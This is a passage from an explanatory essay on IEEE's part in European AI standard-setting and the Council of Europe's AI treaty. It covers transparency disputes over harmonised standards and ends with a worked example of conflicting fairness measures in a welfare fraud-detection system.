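IEEE also pursued its own European label. In November 2024, after Karachalios had left his post, the IEEE Standards Association (2024) announced a joint specification for assessing the trustworthiness of AI systems. Its partners were VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, and two French organisations, Positive AI and the research institute IRT SystemX. The specification combines IEEE CertifAIEd with VDE's and Positive AI's existing schemes, and it grades a system on each principle instead of giving a single pass or fail. According to IEEE, the German government initiative MISSION KI used it to develop its own quality and testing standards.

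The specification's six principles closely match six of the AI HLEG's seven requirements. They omit accountability, which had been a principle of *Ethically Aligned Design* from early on. The match is evidence that the EU's experts influenced IEEE, and it is much clearer than any evidence linking IEEE to the wording of the guidelines.

IEEE and its partners designed the specification to fit the AI Act and contributed it to an IEEE working group, P8000, to turn it into a standard. Neither step gives it legal force. A good grade may reassure a customer and help a company find weaknesses, but the company will still have to show a regulator that it complies with the Act.

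### Who should settle questions of rights

Harmonised standards have long covered properties such as the strength of building materials. For AI, a committee may have to decide how much more often a lending system can wrongly reject applicants from one group than from another, which is partly a question of discrimination. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ho-Dac, 2023) pointed out that the draft Act and the Commission's draft request tied standards to fundamental rights without specifying how the two should relate.

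Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this concern to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, so the people who write them should work as openly as other lawmakers. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and do not disclose who employs their experts. The group called AI standard-setting "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and ensure that consultants disclosed their clients. It also called for public access to the committee's minutes and working documents.

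In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission stressed its control over the result. It decides what to request, sends officials to observe the meetings, and can refuse to cite an inadequate standard. The European Parliament and national governments can also object to a standard after the Commission cites it. But the Commission accepted that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the law's requirements. This limit matters when the technical content includes the choice of a test for discrimination.

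The Commission also defended industry's part in the work. It argued that companies have much of the expertise and will be the main users of the standards. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups, companies that provide AI systems could not take part. This is a good reason to include them, but not to keep their names secret. To justify the secrecy, the Commission argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards.

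The Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. The figure is hard to check because the Commission has no official statistics, the committee's membership list does not show employers, and some of the independents may be consultants with clients in industry. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, since a large company can pay someone to attend meetings for years. The EU funds groups that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and 5Rights, Karachalios's ally on children's services, also takes part. But the Commission acknowledged that the publicly funded groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

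CEN and CENELEC replied that anyone can comment on a finished draft during the public enquiry, and that they had done more than usual to publicise the AI work through a website and a newsletter. IEEE's *Seminar on Human Rights and ICT Standardisation* responds to the wider objection by calling for dialogue between human rights groups and standards bodies, and offers *Ethically Aligned Design* and the IEEE 7000 series as examples of good practice. More dialogue would probably improve the standards, but it would not give the people who write them a democratic mandate.

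The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not settle whether such committees should make these choices.

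The objection is weaker against IEEE's current standards, because European authorities do not have to presume that a company following them complies with the law, and a company can reject IEEE's view of fairness without any legal disadvantage. The objection would apply in full to any IEEE text that became part of a harmonised standard.

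## The Council of Europe and its AI treaty

The Council of Europe is an organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU, founded in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its 46 member states include the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine as well as every EU country. In 2019 it began to study whether the world needed a treaty on AI, and IEEE took part as an observer.

Members of the Council of Europe negotiate a treaty, which the Council calls a convention, and each government then decides whether to join. Signing shows support, but the treaty binds a state only after that state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. Unlike an IEEE standard, which binds nobody by itself, the treaty then requires the state to keep its laws and conduct in line with the text. The treaty affects companies mainly through national law, because the Council cannot pass laws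 that apply directly to companies in all its countries, as the EU can with a law such as the AI Act.

### Two ways into the committee

The Council's governments set up the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) in September 2019, with a mandate until the end of 2021. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), gave each member state one vote. Observers could send representatives at their own expense but could not vote. Companies in the Council's digital partnership were entitled to observe, while most other private organisations had to apply.

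IEEE's involvement began on 26 October 2019, when Clara Neppel, the head of its European operations, wrote to ask for observer status. In her letter, reproduced in the Council of Europe's *Admission of observers to the CAHAI* (2020), she offered IEEE's experience with ethics certification, through the programme later called IEEE CertifAIEd, and the findings of the Global Initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design*. She also offered the knowledge of the Initiative's law committee, which had published conditions for adopting AI in legal systems or excluding it. She argued that IEEE's expertise in standards could help the Council ensure that technology complied with its human rights rules, and proposed Nicolas Economou, co-chair of the law committee, as IEEE's representative.

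According to the Council of Europe's *How to become an observer to the CAHAI*, the committee considered how representative an applicant was, what it could contribute, and whether it had worked with international organisations before. Admission required the committee's unanimous agreement. Without it, two thirds of the members could refer the case to the Committee of Ministers, where the member governments take decisions. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group whose letter was in the same batch as IEEE's, became an observer at the end of June 2020. In July, three other applicants from that batch, including the European Broadcasting Union, failed to win the two-thirds support needed for a referral.

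By then IEEE had joined the digital partnership, which entitled it to observe CAHAI, so it no longer needed the committee's approval. The Council of Europe announced that IEEE joined at a ceremony in Strasbourg on 6 February 2020, along with Intel, the software company Element AI and two other organisations. No vote on Neppel's application has come to light, and the committee's later papers suggest that IEEE took part as a partner. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021) lists IEEE SA with the 26 partner internet companies, not with the 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations.

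IEEE Europe's *IEEE and Council of Europe Collaborate on Metaverse Governance Report* dates IEEE's membership of the partnership to 2018. The Council of Europe's (2022) own history of the partnership is more reliable, because it names everyone who joined in each year. It lists only Cloudflare and the internet providers' association EuroISPA for 2018, and puts IEEE among the members of 2020 and 2021.

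An engineers' association was an unusual member of the partnership. Of its 25 members in 2022, 15 were companies, seven were associations of companies and only three were professional associations. The Council had said that it wanted engineers and standards bodies in the debate as well as large firms, so it presumably valued IEEE for being different. But IEEE joined in the same category as Facebook and Google, a few months after Karachalios had told the privacy commissioners in Tirana that engineers should advise politicians independently of wealthy lobbies.

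### What IEEE told the committee

IEEE's clearest contributions came at a three-day video meeting in July 2020. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) records three remarks by an unnamed IEEE representative. The first was that certification must go "hand in hand with regulation" if principles are to become practice. The second was that the debate had neglected the people who operate AI systems, and that no standards existed for operating AI safely. The third was that any legal instrument should rest on sound evidence, make sense to non-experts, and be technology-neutral so that it could cover future inventions.

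The first remark put IEEE in the middle of the argument over binding rules. Japan wanted to avoid them, and the United States warned against stifling innovation, while Belgium saw growing evidence that a binding framework would add to existing law. IEEE did not present certification as a way to avoid regulation, consistent with what Karachalios had said in Geneva and Tirana. The campaign group Access Now told the same meeting that companies' self-assessments could not guarantee fundamental rights, and asked for oversight bodies. Outside certification partly answers that objection if the criteria are public and companies cannot choose a more lenient certifier.

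The third remark matches the result, since the Council of Europe describes the final treaty as "essentially technology-neutral". This is weak evidence of influence, because the Council's legal director had discussed technology-neutral instruments earlier in the meeting, and the Council's much older convention on cybercrime was also written to be technology-neutral. Another participant in the meeting also thought that binding principles need detailed guidance beneath them. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor whom the committee had asked for a report, proposed a binding treaty with general principles, supplemented by non-binding rules for particular sectors.

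The remark about operators was more distinctive, and it fits the principle of competence that IEEE had added to *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2019. No other speaker in the report raised the lack of standards for operators, and the report records no decision in response. The committee invited companies and civil society to send written contributions by the end of August, but no submission from IEEE has been found.

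In 2021 IEEE was represented in two of CAHAI's working groups. Valcke and Villa (2021), in *Progress Report*, describe the group that selected possible elements for a treaty. Teves and Turbek (2021), in *Progress Report*, describe the group that worked on risk assessment and on advice for public authorities. Both reports list Economou as IEEE's representative and Neppel as his deputy. Neither report attributes any proposal to IEEE.

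There is no record that Karachalios took part personally. Neppel, a member of staff, wrote the application, Economou, a volunteer, held the seat, and Karachalios is on neither working group's list. He may have signed the letter that brought IEEE into the partnership, since he ran IEEE SA at the time, but the Council's announcement does not name the signatories. He deserves some credit as head of the organisation that sent Neppel and Economou, but they did the work.

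### From feasibility study to treaty

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020 and spent the following year considering what a treaty might contain. Valcke and Villa reported that by June 2021 the legal group had agreed that it needed a general definition of an AI system and could base it on the OECD's. The group was also moving towards a risk-based approach, with independent assessments of how a system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It had ruled out requiring states to make developers and users criminally responsible, but had left civil liability open.

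The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. The 46 member states took part, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. According to the Council, 68 representatives of civil society, academia, industry and other international organisations were also involved. Under the Council of Europe's terms of reference for the CAI, partner companies could still observe without a vote, so IEEE kept its access, but the terms do not show how IEEE used it.

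The Committee of Ministers adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 17 May 2024, after Karachalios had left his post. It is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature that September, and countries outside Europe can join.

Progress since then has been slow. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, showed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026. The first binding AI treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five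 but not the three. CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies* reports that a new committee on digital technologies has been encouraging governments to ratify since January 2026.

### What the treaty leaves to standards

The Convention's articles do not require the use of any technical standard or name any standards body. Governments must promote the reliability of AI systems, for example through requirements on quality and security, but may choose how. The explanatory report published with the treaty does present standards as one way to build justified confidence in a system, and calls for a transparent and inclusive process for writing them. Like the OECD's clause on standards, this description applies equally to IEEE and its competitors.

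In a declaration attached to its ratification, the EU said that it would apply the Convention to companies through the AI Act. The harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC are therefore the most likely to put the treaty's principles into practice within the EU. Norway declared that it would apply the Convention's principles to private companies directly, which leaves more room for other standards, although nothing obliges Norway to use IEEE's.

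The Council also has a method for assessing risk, called HUDERIA, which began in the CAHAI working group that Teves and Turbek chaired. Their 2021 outline had four steps, in which an assessor identifies the rights a system could affect, judges the likely impact, checks what controls exist, and then looks for ways to reduce any harm and repeats the check. Because democracy and the rule of law are hard to measure, the group used particular human rights as proxies for them. The Council adopted the methodology in 2024 and a more detailed model in 2025. HUDERIA is guidance, and a government can meet its duties under the Convention in other ways.

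HUDERIA does some of the same work as IEEE 7000, but a team using IEEE 7000 starts from the values of the people affected, while an assessor using HUDERIA starts from rights that the law already protects. HUDERIA also continues throughout a system's life. Checking for harm, reducing it and checking again is the usual pattern of risk management, so the resemblance is not a sign of IEEE's influence, although Economou and Neppel could have contributed to the early drafts.

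### The metaverse paper

IEEE's most visible work with the Council concerned the metaverse rather than the AI treaty, and came after Karachalios's time as managing director. In 2024 the Council invited IEEE SA to co-author a paper on how these shared, immersive virtual worlds might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. More than 50 IEEE experts and volunteers helped draft it. According to IEEE Europe, the Council had never before worked with an outside organisation in this way.

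IEEE certainly helped to write the issues paper, while its role in writing the Convention is in doubt. But the paper does not bind any government. The Council followed it with a study of freedom of expression in the metaverse, and IEEE SA represented the standards community at an online expert meeting on 2 October 2025. The study could lead to a recommendation by the Committee of Ministers, which would not be binding either.

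IEEE Europe reports that the Council acknowledged at this stage that standards provide the "how" to the "what" in legal instruments. The wording is IEEE's, and IEEE benefits from it, but Bjørn Berge, a senior Council official, soon said much the same in public. In *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, a December 2025 speech at the summit that produced the Seoul Statement, he said that the Convention sets out the principles and that standards bodies then "build the operational detail". He named IEEE among those bodies, after ISO, IEC and ITU, and called their expertise in defining metrics and benchmarks indispensable.

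### Where the "how" decides the "what"

The division makes sense for much technical work. A treaty can require that people be able to challenge a decision, and a standard can specify which records a system must keep so that someone can reconstruct the decision. Dozens of governments could never have agreed on the format of a log file, and they did not need to. Metrics are harder to separate from the law's aims, because choosing what to measure can determine who is harmed by a system's mistakes.

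Suppose a welfare agency uses AI to select claims for fraud investigation. It receives 1,000 claims from each of two ethnic groups. In group A, 200 claims are fraudulent, and in group B, 50 are. In both groups, the system catches 80 per cent of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones.

An honest claimant runs the same 10 per cent risk of investigation in either group, so the system treats the groups equally on that measure. But the agency investigates 240 people in group A, of whom 80 (a third) are honest, and 135 in group B, of whom 95 (70 per cent) are honest. If fairness means that suspicion should be equally reliable for everyone, the system fails badly. The agency could equalise both measures only by catching a much larger share of the fraud in group B than in group A, which would be unequal in another way, or by no longer flagging honest people at all.

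The Convention obliges states to respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, but it does not specify which of these measures to use. If a standard requires the first one, its drafters have decided to accept that suspicion will be less reliable for group B. They make a similar decision when they set an acceptable error rate. Halving the rate of false alarms would spare almost 90 honest people an investigation but would probably let more fraud through, and no engineering principle determines the right balance between the two. Critics raised this objection against the EU's standards committees, and it applies here for the same reason.

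CAHAI experts Valcke and Villa warned that choosing the elements of a treaty would "involve some political choices" as well as technical ones. At the July 2020 meeting, Catelijne Muller of the AI policy group ALLAI asked the committee to begin with "Question Zero", whether society wants a particular application at all. Certification cannot settle that question, because it applies only after someone has decided to build the system.

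Standards bodies can avoid some of the difficulty. A standard could define several measures of bias, explain how they conflict, and require the agency to state which one it used and why. A legislature or regulator could then choose the measure and set the limit, and engineers would specify how to test for it. This is slower than letting a committee choose, and some governments will be tempted to leave the decision to the experts. Even if they do, the Convention gives no presumption of conformity to a system that meets a standard, so a court could still find that the welfare agency had discriminated even though its system had passed every test.
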